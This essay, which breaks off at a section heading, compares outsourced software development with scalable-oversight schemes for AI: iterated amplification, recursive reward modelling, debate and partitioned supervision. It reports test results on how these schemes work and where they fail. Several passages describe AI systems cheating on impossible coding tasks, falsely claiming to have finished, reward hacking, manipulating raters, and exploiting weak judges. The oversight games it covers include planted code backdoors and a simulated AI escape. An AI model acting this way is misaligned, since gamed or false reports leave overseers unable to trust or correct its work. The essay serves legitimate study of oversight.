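# What outsourced software work teaches about splitting up and checking AI work

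## How outsourced software work is organised

Outsourcing software work means buying programming from another firm or person, nearby or abroad. The client orders the software and must later decide whether to accept it. The vendor, a firm or freelancer, builds it. Clients rarely watch the vendor work. They describe what they want in advance, often in pieces, and check what the vendor delivers.

AI safety researchers have a similar problem. They want a person or a weaker AI system to judge the work of a more capable AI system, and several of their proposals would split a hard task into parts small enough for that overseer to judge. The overseer, like a software client, has to judge work that it did not do and may not fully understand. Software clients have had to do this for decades, with their own money at stake.

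### How large the trade became

The growth of India's software exports is easy to follow because the country's central bank surveys them every year. According to Aspray's *The Role of Policy in the Rise of the Indian Software*, the export business began in 1974, when the American computer maker Burroughs asked the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services to send programmers to the United States to install software for Burroughs's customers. In 1980, 21 Indian firms together exported only $4 million of software. Their programmers worked on the client's premises and under the client's direction, so the client could see much of the work directly. By 1990 India had about 700 software firms, most of them small, and two-thirds of the firms exported to just one client each.

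During the 1990s much of the work moved away from the client's premises. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained in *Offshoring* (2006) that the internet, satellite links and cheaper telecommunications let programmers stay in India while working for American clients. The rush to repair old programs before the year 2000 brought more Indian programmers into this work. At first American firms sent abroad tasks they could reduce to step-by-step instructions and have done remotely. They later sent design and research too, but in 2006 GAO still classed most of the Indian work as lower-level programming.

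India exported $204.7 billion of software services in the financial year 2024–25, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Survey on Computer Software and Information Technology Enabled Services Exports* (2025). The bank's figure for 2025–26 was $221.4 billion, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). Computer services made up $153.4 billion of the 2025–26 total, and the rest was engineering and business-process work such as bookkeeping. Vendors delivered 91.7 per cent of the total off-site, nearly the reverse of 1980, when most work was done on-site. The bank breaks exports down by activity, destination and mode of delivery, but not by whether the buyer is an outside client or the exporter's own parent company, so the total measures remote work in general and outsourcing only roughly.

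### One project from start to finish

*Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) documents a small purchase of software in unusual detail. The client, the software engineering department of Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, wanted a web-based system to keep track of its empirical studies. Simula hired four vendors to build the same system in parallel because its researchers wanted to compare them. Otherwise each project ran much like a normal one, and an experienced consultant advised Simula so that it behaved like a realistic buyer.

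The project began with the specification, the written statement of what the delivered work must do. Three people who had no direct part in the rest of the project wrote the eleven-page document. They concentrated on functions and asked for a look similar to that of the general web system Simula already used. At this stage, a client knows what the software is for, who will use it and what irritates those users about the present arrangement, but has little idea what the work will cost or which requests are hard to meet. A vendor works from the specification and what it remembers from similar jobs.

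Simula sent its call for tender to 81 companies and got 35 bids, all from firms it had never dealt with. Every bid gave a firm price, which stays the same however many hours the work takes. Most bidders also sketched an analysis and design of the system, described how they would do the work and estimated the hours for each activity. Only some offered a schedule. Anda and colleagues thought this was probably because promising a date is a risk for the bidder.

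At the bidding stage, the advantage in knowledge shifts to the vendor, which knows how busy its people are, how much profit it has allowed for and how badly it wants the job. Anda and colleagues point out that some companies bid low to get into a new market. The client can't tell from a low price alone whether the vendor is efficient, wants a foothold in the market or has misread the specification.

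At the contract meetings that followed, Simula read the CV of each person the vendors proposed and negotiated for teams whose members had about three years' experience in software development. Each team consisted of two developers and a project manager. The contract fixed the price and the delivery date; other types of contract put the risk of a bad estimate on the client. A client can learn little about a programmer's ability from a CV, while the vendor has worked with the person. Economists call this sort of relationship a principal–agent problem. The client, as principal, is unsure how able its agent is, what the agent wants from the deal, and what the agent does day to day.

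Two developers have little work to divide between them, and the vendor can divide it without telling the client. On a larger job, someone has to divide the program into modules, parts that different people build separately, and specify each module's interface, which is what the other parts may rely on. A client has to understand the design fairly well to do this itself, but if it leaves the division to the vendor, it may never learn where the module boundaries are.

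During the build, the client and vendors communicated by e-mail and through an issue tracker, a shared list in which each question or fault has its own entry. Simula's project manager and user representative, who had ten and five years of industry experience respectively, answered the vendors' questions. A client can learn from questions where the specification is unclear, but developers ask only about the gaps they notice. If both sides think a sentence is clear but read it differently, neither has a reason to ask about it, and the developer builds something other than what the client expects.

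At delivery, the vendor knows which parts it tested properly and which it rushed, while the client has a program it can run. The client carries out an acceptance test, a check of whether the delivery meets the specification. Simula tested thoroughly that the functions it had asked for were there, but this could not fully establish how easy the system was to use or how easy the code would be to change. It turned to a research institute that specialises in human-computer interaction to assess the first, and hired two senior practitioners to evaluate the second. Simula had research reasons for this expense; an ordinary buyer of so small a system would probably have run the program, found that it worked and paid. When a delivery fails the test, somebody has to redo part of the work. The two sides may argue over who pays for this rework, since it matters whether the vendor departed from the specification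 or the client changed its mind.

Integration, the joining of separately built parts into a working whole, is a minor task for a small web system of this kind but a separate job on big systems. GAO observed that programs and modules can come from many places, but that integrating them takes some focal point that can work closely with all of those places. Each vendor knows its own module, so whoever integrates them may be the first to see how two modules behave together and to discover that their builders made incompatible assumptions.

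The last and longest stage is maintenance. According to Anda and colleagues, keeping a system up to date often costs more than building it. By this stage Simula, the client, no longer had access to the original developers, and it had to expect that later changes would be made by programmers who knew Java well but barely knew the system. Simula owned the code, but much of the knowledge of why it was written that way had left with the developers.

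### Outsourcing, offshore sites and freelance marketplaces

Simula's vendors all operated in Norway, so Simula outsourced the work without offshoring it. *Revisiting the Global Software Engineering Terminology* (Tell, Giuffrida and Shah, 2013) distinguishes the two terms. Outsourcing means having an external company do the work, while offshoring means having it done in another country. A firm that moves its programming to its own subsidiary abroad is therefore offshoring but not outsourcing. Distributed development is the wider term for software that teams at different sites build together, whether or not they belong to one firm.

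Most evidence about remote software work comes from three settings. In outsourcing between firms, as at Simula, two companies with separate owners and habits work together under a contract.

Developers at different sites of a single firm may have to cope with time differences, but unlike outside contractors they don't have to bid for the work or justify invoices. Microsoft built Windows Vista entirely in-house, with developers in 59 buildings on 21 campuses in Asia, Europe and North America. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) studied that project in *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* and stress that all the sites had used the same process and tools for years. They also name some difficulties of outsourcing that are unrelated to distance, including finding a company with the right expertise, working with people who follow a different process, and managing an unequal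 relationship between the two sides.

Freelance marketplaces are websites where clients post jobs and vendors bid for them. Jørgensen's *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace* describes one called vWorker, which later merged with Freelancer.com. The site guaranteed that vendors were paid for completed work and that clients did not have to pay for work of too low quality. It also arbitrated disputes, tested vendors' skills, and published the ratings that clients and vendors gave each other. Clients and vendors typically never met, and in nine out of ten projects they were in different countries. Nearly all the jobs had a fixed price. They were small, averaging $146, though the largest reached $30,000.

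A finding from one of these settings may not hold in another. Bird and colleagues studied distance among people who shared an employer and a set of tools, and a client that hires an unknown firm abroad has neither advantage. Marketplace records are good evidence on how clients choose among strangers but poor evidence on dividing and integrating large systems, since a $146 job seldom has modules that need separate teams. Jørgensen also warns that the data mainly generalise to similar marketplaces.

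The measures of failure also differ. Bird and colleagues counted failures in the six months after Vista's release. Jørgensen counted a project as failed if somebody cancelled it or the client rated the result "poor" or worse, and concedes that some apparent successes would have been failures if the client had tested the work better. A program that satisfied the client but lost data three months later would be a success by Jørgensen's measure, but Bird and colleagues would have counted the data loss as a failure.

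### Decomposable, specifiable, verifiable

Whether a client can safely buy work from someone it cannot watch depends a good deal on the work itself. Three properties matter most, and each varies by degree.

A task is decomposable if you can separate it into parts with few dependencies between them. Converting four hundred report layouts from an old system to a new one is decomposable, because four hundred people could each convert one without speaking to one another. Speeding up a slow booking system is not, because the delay may come from how the database, the network and the page code interact, and a fix in one place can move the delay to another.

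A task is specifiable if someone can describe the wanted result before the work is done. A function that calculates the sales tax on an invoice is specifiable because the rates and rules are already written down. However, a client who wants a screen that first-time users will find pleasant can recognise one on seeing it but cannot describe it beforehand. Simula got around this problem by referring to its existing web system, which works only for a client that already has a suitable example.

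A task is verifiable if checking the result takes less work than producing it. Drawing up a school timetable by hand can take days, but confirming that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once takes far less time. Copying thousands of handwritten records into a new database is not verifiable in this sense, because the checker has to read the handwriting again to be sure that a record is right, and reading the handwriting was most of the job. Checking a random sample gives a quick estimate of how many records are wrong, but does not show which ones.

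The record-copying job also shows that a task can have two of the properties without the third. It splits into thousands of independent pieces, and a single line of instructions covers them all, but checking everything takes nearly as much work as the copying. Simula's system was mixed in a different way, because its functions were easy enough to verify but judging the quality of its code took experts.

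Verifiability compares the cost of doing a task with the cost of checking it, so it can change when either cost does. If the cost of doing the task falls by 90% and the cost of checking it stays the same, the task may no longer be verifiable in this sense, even though the task itself hasn't changed.

### The counterparts in AI oversight

Proposals for oversight by decomposition divide AI work into subtasks. An overseer judges the subtasks, and a person or system then combines those judgements into a verdict on the whole. The roles in an outsourced project correspond to roles in AI oversight roughly as follows.

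| Outsourced software | AI oversight | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Overseer (a person or a weaker AI system) | Decides whether the work is good enough |
| Vendor | The more capable AI system | Does the work |
| Specification | Instruction, or the reward used in training | Conveys what the work should achieve |
| Acceptance test | Evaluation | Checks the result |

An instruction is fairly similar to a specification, since both put what somebody wants in writing. A reward is a score that developers give a system's outputs during training so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. It is less similar to a specification, and resembles the vendor's fee at least as much.

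## How oversight schemes split up and check AI work

AI developers need judgements of an AI system's work at two points. During training, the judgements become the reward, so a judge that is easily fooled can teach the system to fool judges. Before the work is used, someone has to decide whether to accept it. Scalable oversight is the problem of getting reliable judgements at both points when people can no longer judge the work directly.

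Some work hardly needs a human judge, since a simple program can tell who won a game of Go. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) deals with tasks at the other extreme, such as designing a city's transit system, where the results may take ten years to show. For such tasks, developers often reward something easier to measure. If they reward user satisfaction, the AI may learn to make its work look better than it is or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

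Some newer AI systems already cheat or falsely claim to have finished when given work they cannot do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Suppose an AI system has rewritten the payments code of an online shop. The change covers 30,000 lines in 400 files, and an engineer has one day to decide whether it is safe to release. The change has one serious fault. When the bank is slow to reply, the new code sends the payment request again, but the code that records payments doesn't check for duplicates, because the old program never sent a request twice. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they charge some customers twice. In 2018, researchers at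 OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three schemes that might help her.

### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person divides a question and copies of an AI system answer the parts. The engineer can't say whether the change is safe, so she asks narrower questions, such as whether the new code can charge a card without an order and what it does when the bank is slow. A separate copy of the system answers each one, and she can ask more as the answers come in. She then combines the answers into a verdict herself. Christiano and colleagues hoped that people could divide a question after looking at only small parts of a long document, in which case she wouldn't have to read the whole change.

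The AI system then trains on her verdicts, learning to give in a single step the answer that she and the copies reached together. After each round, the improved system supplies the copies for the next. Since her time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate how she picks subquestions and combines answers, and this model generates the training data. The engineer judges the subanswers only when deciding how to use them, and nobody grades them separately.

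The scheme works only if a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the system has something to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five toy problems. In one, the system had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, you can ask for its position after 16 and then ask where another 16 would take it. The system learned all five problems almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while direct training took tens of millions of correct answers.

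However, a fixed program divided the problems in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results therefore don't show whether people can divide real problems. Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of division, because each right answer depended on several right answers at the level below.

The engineer will find the double charge only if one of her questions covers both pieces of code. If she asks about each file separately, she may get 400 correct answers and still release a faulty program.

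### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divides up the checking but not the work. One AI system writes the entire code change, and the engineer scores it with help from earlier AI systems. One might summarise what has changed while another tries unusual orders to see if anything breaks. She weighs their reports when deciding on a score. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict her scores and then supplies the reward in training. Once the new system is good enough, it can help her score its successor.

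The helpers had the same kind of training on easier tasks. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager, up to the chief executive, only has to evaluate their direct reports, with help from other teams.

Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for a bare yes-or-no answer, which is as hard to judge as to work out. "Is it safe to release?" is a yes-or-no question, so a helper that only reported "yes" would be no use to the engineer, who needs reasons she can check.

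She also has to divide the evaluation so that the helpers cover every aspect of the program. If no helper checks some aspect, the new system can get it wrong without lowering its score. Nobody will catch the double charge unless a helper is assigned to check what happens when the bank replies slowly. Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI system propose the list of things to check and another look for omissions, which depends on whether the second system can think of what the first forgot.

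They left open whether errors accumulate. A small mistake by a helper might cause a larger one in the system it helps train, or the process might correct itself. If the errors stay within bounds, the argument for trusting the whole series resembles a proof by induction, in which each system is trustworthy because the one before it was.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, then the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, but neither system is assigned a side, so both may give the same answer.

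Suppose Alice tells the engineer that the change is safe. Bob objects that a slow response from the bank leads to a second charge. Alice says the payment record catches duplicates, and Bob challenges her to quote the line that does so. She can't, and the engineer has had to read perhaps thirty lines out of 30,000. The debaters have divided the task by choosing what to argue about, and the engineer has judged only the point where the argument stopped. The engineer doesn't need to combine several judgements, because one successful objection decides the matter. Debate handles this fault better than questions about single files do, because Bob can see the whole program and bring the two pieces of code together.

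All this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds and Bob is as capable as Alice, his failure to find a good objection is evidence that there isn't one.

A counting example shows why short debates can settle large questions. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that one number is prime.

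In the language of complexity theory, a judge limited to quick checks can verify a proposed answer to any problem in the class NP. The same judge watching perfectly played debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Quick" and "reasonable" here mean growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

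Real debaters don't play perfectly, and real evidence doesn't always add up as neatly as primes. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether debate gives the right result when a judge has to weigh many considerations. If the case against release is twenty mild doubts, the engineer learns little by settling one of them.

Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, was given only six pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and without that rule the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. The debaters could not lie about the pixels themselves, and the judge had no opinions for a debater to flatter, so the result is weak evidence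 about human judges.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Much of this work rests on what Ought, a non-profit research organisation, named the factored cognition hypothesis, which holds that hard thinking can be divided into self-contained subtasks for people or machines to do. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes these subtasks as "small and mostly context-free contributions" from workers who "don't know the big picture". Iterated amplification depends most heavily on the hypothesis. Recursive reward modelling requires only that the evaluation can be divided, and debate requires less still, because the debaters know the whole problem even if the judge doesn't.

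Ought explains the hypothesis with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, but you can hand out tasks to 100 very fast copies of yourself, each of which also has fifteen minutes. Then each copy gets 100 copies of its own. The 10,000 copies in the bottom layer have 2,500 hours of thinking time between them, more than a working year, though each works for only fifteen minutes. Could they review the payments code as well as somebody who had worked on it for a year?

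The evidence is mixed on how capable a group can become by dividing up a task. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session on task decomposition, cites the moon landing as evidence in favour, since no individual could have managed it. As evidence against, it cites a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs, even though grandmasters coordinated them. The summary also objects that some tasks consist of steps that must follow one another, but Christiano and colleagues weaken this objection by allowing each copy of the AI to start after the last has finished. Ought also tried task decomposition with human workers, in relay programming and in checking arguments piece by piece.

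Whether the divided system stays trustworthy is a separate question from how well it reviews code. It might review code well and still have picked up a habit of approving doubtful changes, and even an honest system might miss important problems. *AGISF Week 4* notes that things could go wrong when copies work together or when a new system learns to imitate their combined answers. Christiano and colleagues thought coordinating copies would be easier than running a human team, partly because each copy is trained only to solve the problem it gets, so nobody has to manage conflicting interests. But this assumes that training gives the copies the aims their developers wanted.

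Ought favours what it calls process-based systems, in which people supervise the steps of the reasoning and not just the result. This should make it harder for a system to hide its aims. Iterated amplification loses some of this benefit because it uses the steps only to produce training data, and the trained system may work in a completely different way. An engineer who approved every step has therefore checked how the training answers were produced, but not how the trained system reaches its own answers.

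### Tests of debate with people and with AI judges

Debate has had the most testing. In early experiments, it helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not. When everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An engineer reviewing code is closer to the second case, since she can open any file.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers designed the topics and questions so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one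 answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The improvement is real but leaves people only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance.

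*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to the engineer's problem. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI system proposed a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker system, which could see both the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also argued for its solution without a critic.

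The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker systems, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have approved. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

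Removing the rebuttals also made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the original theory, in which debate gets its power from many rounds of narrowing down the dispute. Rebuttals may still matter in training, which the experiment did not cover.

Training experiments also provide some evidence. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a debate with a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and then an AI judge's verdict. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. According to Carro and colleagues, this was the first evidence that debate reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. They also cite an experiment in which debaters got better at mathematics but learned to exploit their weaker judge.

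Researchers have also trained a single model to divide tasks, solve the parts and evaluate them (*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, 2026). Each ability needed its own training signal, and rewarding good divisions helped most when the parts depended on one another. But the researchers trained the evaluations against verified outcomes, which the engineer lacks.

### How far ahead of its overseer a system can be

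Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI systems play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

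1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal score, and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then worked out how each player's score in a game rises with its general ability. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

They used the results to study nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and three steps at 90% each have only a 73% chance of all succeeding. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. The table gives estimated success rates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

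| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

A judge who picked sides at random in debate would score 50%, so debate's large lead over the other schemes overstates how well it works. The rates fall further as the gap widens, and debate's settles at about 50%.

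Of the games, Backdoor Code is the most like reviewing a software release. More capable opponents won more often because more of their planted faults worked, not because they hid them better. The 10% estimate comes from lines fitted to the results, and it seems hard to reconcile with the games themselves, in which even the strongest opponents won barely more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers. The programs were also simpler than real ones, and Engels and colleagues note that a real attack could be spread over several files. They also note that mistakes in one step of nested oversight might affect the next, which simply multiplying the steps' success rates ignores.

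### Dividing supervision by expertise

Some tasks are hard to split up because each part of the answer draws on several fields at once. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) leaves such tasks whole and divides the supervision among specialists. For example, a heart specialist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often rule out a heart problem.

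Say the shop's payments sometimes fail after the release, and an AI system has to say which of four parts of the program caused each failure. For each one, the shop picks a part at random and asks the specialist in it whether that part was to blame. Most of the time the specialist says no, which rules out one option. Let K be the number of options and q the share of these cases in which the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The system's accuracy is then estimated as

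(K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With four options, a system that guesses at random avoids the option known to be wrong 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 25%. A system that avoids it 90% of the time gets 70%. Knowing that one option is wrong gives less information than knowing the correct answer, so the shop needs more cases to get an equally precise estimate. It needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the true accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is nearly four times as many.

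Yin and colleagues tried the method on standard AI tests and on medical and financial questions. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved. But the method estimates how often a system is right over many cases, so the engineer can't use it to decide whether to approve this particular release. It also needs a list of options with exactly one correct answer, whereas with the double charge, both specialists could reasonably say that their own code was fine.

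### Assumptions that outsourcing can test

The schemes that divide work need parts that people can separate. For example, someone reviewing the code that resends payments shouldn't have to know how another file records them. Firms with several development sites make a similar assumption when they give each team its own module, and the delays and defects that follow give some idea of how separate the modules were.

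These schemes also assume that each part can be described well enough for a worker who knows nothing else. A copy in iterated amplification has only the question it receives and whatever it can look up. An outside vendor is slightly better off because it has a specification and a client who answers e-mails, so contracts between firms test this assumption under somewhat easier conditions.

The overseer then has to judge each part separately. Clients on freelance marketplaces routinely judge small jobs this way, though not always carefully.

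Finally, an oversight scheme has to combine sound parts into a sound whole. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that recursive reward modelling or debate can yet combine evidence whose errors are correlated. Parts can also be missing. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared ways for AI judges to check an answer against a reference text. When the judges assessed how much of the reference an answer covered, checking the answer claim by claim gave them no list of what it had left out. Dividing up the reference instead did give them a list, and was the most accurate method on one set of questions. The engineer has the same problem with the duplicate check, which isn't in any of the 400 files because it was never written. A software client may accept every module and not discover such a gap until integration.

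## Dividing software so that separate teams can build it

Before several teams can build a program at once, someone has to decide where each team's work ends. According to a 1970 textbook, well-defined modules would let teams write and test their parts independently. Parnas (1972) pointed out in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that such advice usually left out how to choose the modules.

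### Hiding the decisions that are likely to change

Parnas's example was a program that makes an index from lines of text, such as book titles. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until every word has been first, then lists all the resulting lines alphabetically. "Repairing Old Bridges" also appears as "Old Bridges Repairing" and "Bridges Repairing Old", so a reader can find the title under any of its words. A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as if it were a large project.

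Most programmers would have divided the program by processing step. One module reads the lines and stores them in memory, the next works out the shifted versions, a third sorts them, and a fourth prints them. A small control module runs the others in order. Each module reads tables that earlier modules left in memory, so its programmer has to know exactly how those tables are laid out.

Parnas proposed adding a module that only stores lines. If another module needs the third character of the second word of line 40, it calls a function in the storage module, which returns that character. The programmers of the other modules never learn how the storage works. Similarly, the shifting module supplies shifted lines on request, and the programmers of other modules can't tell whether it stored them beforehand or computed them when asked.

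Parnas then listed five decisions that somebody might well want to change, and compared which modules each change would affect.

| Likely change | Modules affected if divided by step | Modules affected if divided Parnas's way |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Not keeping every line in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing characters differently in memory | All | Line storage |
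| Storing shifted lines in full, not as an index | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting entries as needed, not all at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Parnas's criterion follows from the table. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, gives each one to a single module, and writes interfaces that reveal as little as possible about how the modules work. Parnas called this information hiding. It should also let teams start sooner, because they only have to agree on the names of functions and the kind of data each one takes. Teams that divide the program by processing step must first design the shared tables together.

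Parnas's argument rests on an example he chose himself, though students had built the program his way in a class project. He admits that his view of which version is easier to understand is subjective, and that constant calls between modules can slow a program down. He also found a mistake in his own design. He had specified the order in which the shifting module supplies its lines, which ruled out a version that produced them alphabetically and needed no sorting. Designers of large programs will surely also reveal too much in their interfaces, since Parnas did so in a small one.

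The two divisions could even produce the same running program, since Parnas defines a module as an assignment of responsibility rather than a piece of the finished code. So a client can't tell from an acceptance test how well a vendor divided the work. The client may find out a year later, when it asks for a small change and the vendor quotes a price for altering every module.

### Conway's law

Parnas assumed that a designer is free to choose the modules. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that the choice is partly made already, because any organisation that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organisation's own communication structure. Conway later recalled that the Harvard Business Review rejected the article because he hadn't proved his claim. The computing magazine Datamation published it instead. Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book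 on managing software projects, named the idea Conway's law.

Two modules fit together only if their builders agree on an interface, which is hard to do if they never speak. Chidera (2022), summarising Conway's article, quotes his conclusion that a given organisation can't produce some designs "because the necessary communication paths do not exist". Suppose a shop hires one vendor for its website and another for its payments, and the two communicate only through the shop's manager. A shared customer database would need constant agreement between the vendors, so each will probably keep its own, leaving the shop with two addresses for the same customer.

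A client that signs contracts with three vendors before anyone has designed the system has probably committed to a program in three parts, whether or not the boundaries between those parts hide any design decision worth hiding from the other teams.

Herbsleb and colleagues studied six projects at the telecommunications company Lucent, all cases of distributed development within the company. *The Geography of Coordination*, by Grinter, Herbsleb and Perry, reports that product groups divided work between sites by part of the product, by stage of development, by area of expertise, or by separating a common core from the versions customised for particular customers. Herbsleb reports in *Building a Socio-Technical Theory of Coordination* that none of these was best everywhere. Keeping the core at one large site gave a single organisation full responsibility for the hardest part and let the customising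 teams get to know their customers. But the core developers tended to make changes without much thought for the customised versions, and the customising teams struggled to get their questions answered.

### Measuring who needs to talk to whom

Herbsleb later described a software project as a large set of decisions that constrain one another. Different people make these decisions, and none of them knows all the constraints. When a developer unknowingly violates a constraint, it causes a defect or rework.

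Nobody can list every decision in a large project, so Cataldo, Herbsleb and colleagues devised a measure that treats each source file as a set of decisions. Two files count as dependent if programmers have changed them together for the same piece of work, and the dependency is stronger the more often they have done so.

Say three developers maintain a hotel's booking program, which has four files. The task assignment matrix, TA, shows how many times each developer has changed each file.

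| TA | Prices | Discounts | Invoices | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Karl | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The task dependency matrix, TD, shows how often each pair of files has changed together. Its diagonal is set to zero here to keep the sums short. This doesn't affect the result for any pair of developers, because no two of them work on the same file.

| TD | Prices | Discounts | Invoices | Reports |
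|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Discounts | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invoices | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reports | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The coordination requirements matrix, CR, is then

CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ,

where TAᵀ is TA with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying TA by TD shows how strongly each developer's work is tied to each file. For Ines, this gives 2 × (0, 4, 5, 0) + 1 × (4, 0, 0, 0) = (4, 8, 10, 0). Multiplying by TAᵀ converts the files back into the people who work on them. Karl has changed only the invoices file, three times, so the entry for Ines and Karl is 10 × 3 = 30.

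| CR | Ines | Karl | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 16 | 30 | 0 |
| Karl | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| Ruth | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Ines and Karl need to coordinate a lot, Karl and Ruth a little, and Ines and Ruth not at all. (The 16 is Ines's need to coordinate with herself.) The next step is to see which of these pairs actually coordinate. If Ines and Karl are on the same team and Ruth is on another, one of the two pairs that need to coordinate does so, and the match, which Herbsleb calls congruence, is 0.5. Because congruence counts pairs without weighting them by how much they need to coordinate, it would also be 0.5 if Karl shared a team with Ruth instead of Ines, even though his need to coordinate with Ines is five times as great.

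### What happened when communication matched the need

Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, applied the measure to two large projects at different companies. Both were distributed development projects in which no outside client bought the work from a vendor. In one, 114 developers in eight teams at three North American sites built a data storage system. In the other, 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India built software for cars.

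For each file, they recorded whether programmers had changed it to fix a serious defect. In the storage project, they counted defects reported after release. In the car project, they counted defects found during integration and system testing, because faults in a released car are rare and can force a recall. They treated two developers as coordinating if they belonged to the same team. They then compared the files with the lowest and highest observed congruence.

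| Project | Lowest congruence | Highest congruence | Fall in estimated chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data storage | 0.156 | 0.421 | 18.6% |
| Car software | 0.009 | 0.891 | 7.6% |

Developers also finished changes faster when congruence was higher. Each kind of coordination had a fairly small effect on speed, but together they were the second most important influence in the storage project and the third in the car project, behind various types of experience. In the storage project, Cataldo and Herbsleb could also see who had discussed a change in chat or in the change-tracking system. Discussion between the people who needed to coordinate was associated with fewer defects and faster work, even after accounting for who shared a team.

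These are associations, not experimental results. Cataldo and Herbsleb controlled for the size of each file, the amount of code changed and the number of dependencies, but managers don't assign developers to teams at random, so some of the better-matched work may have been easier. Still, the results pointed the same way in both projects, which differed greatly in age, methods and product.

### Modular design and supervision

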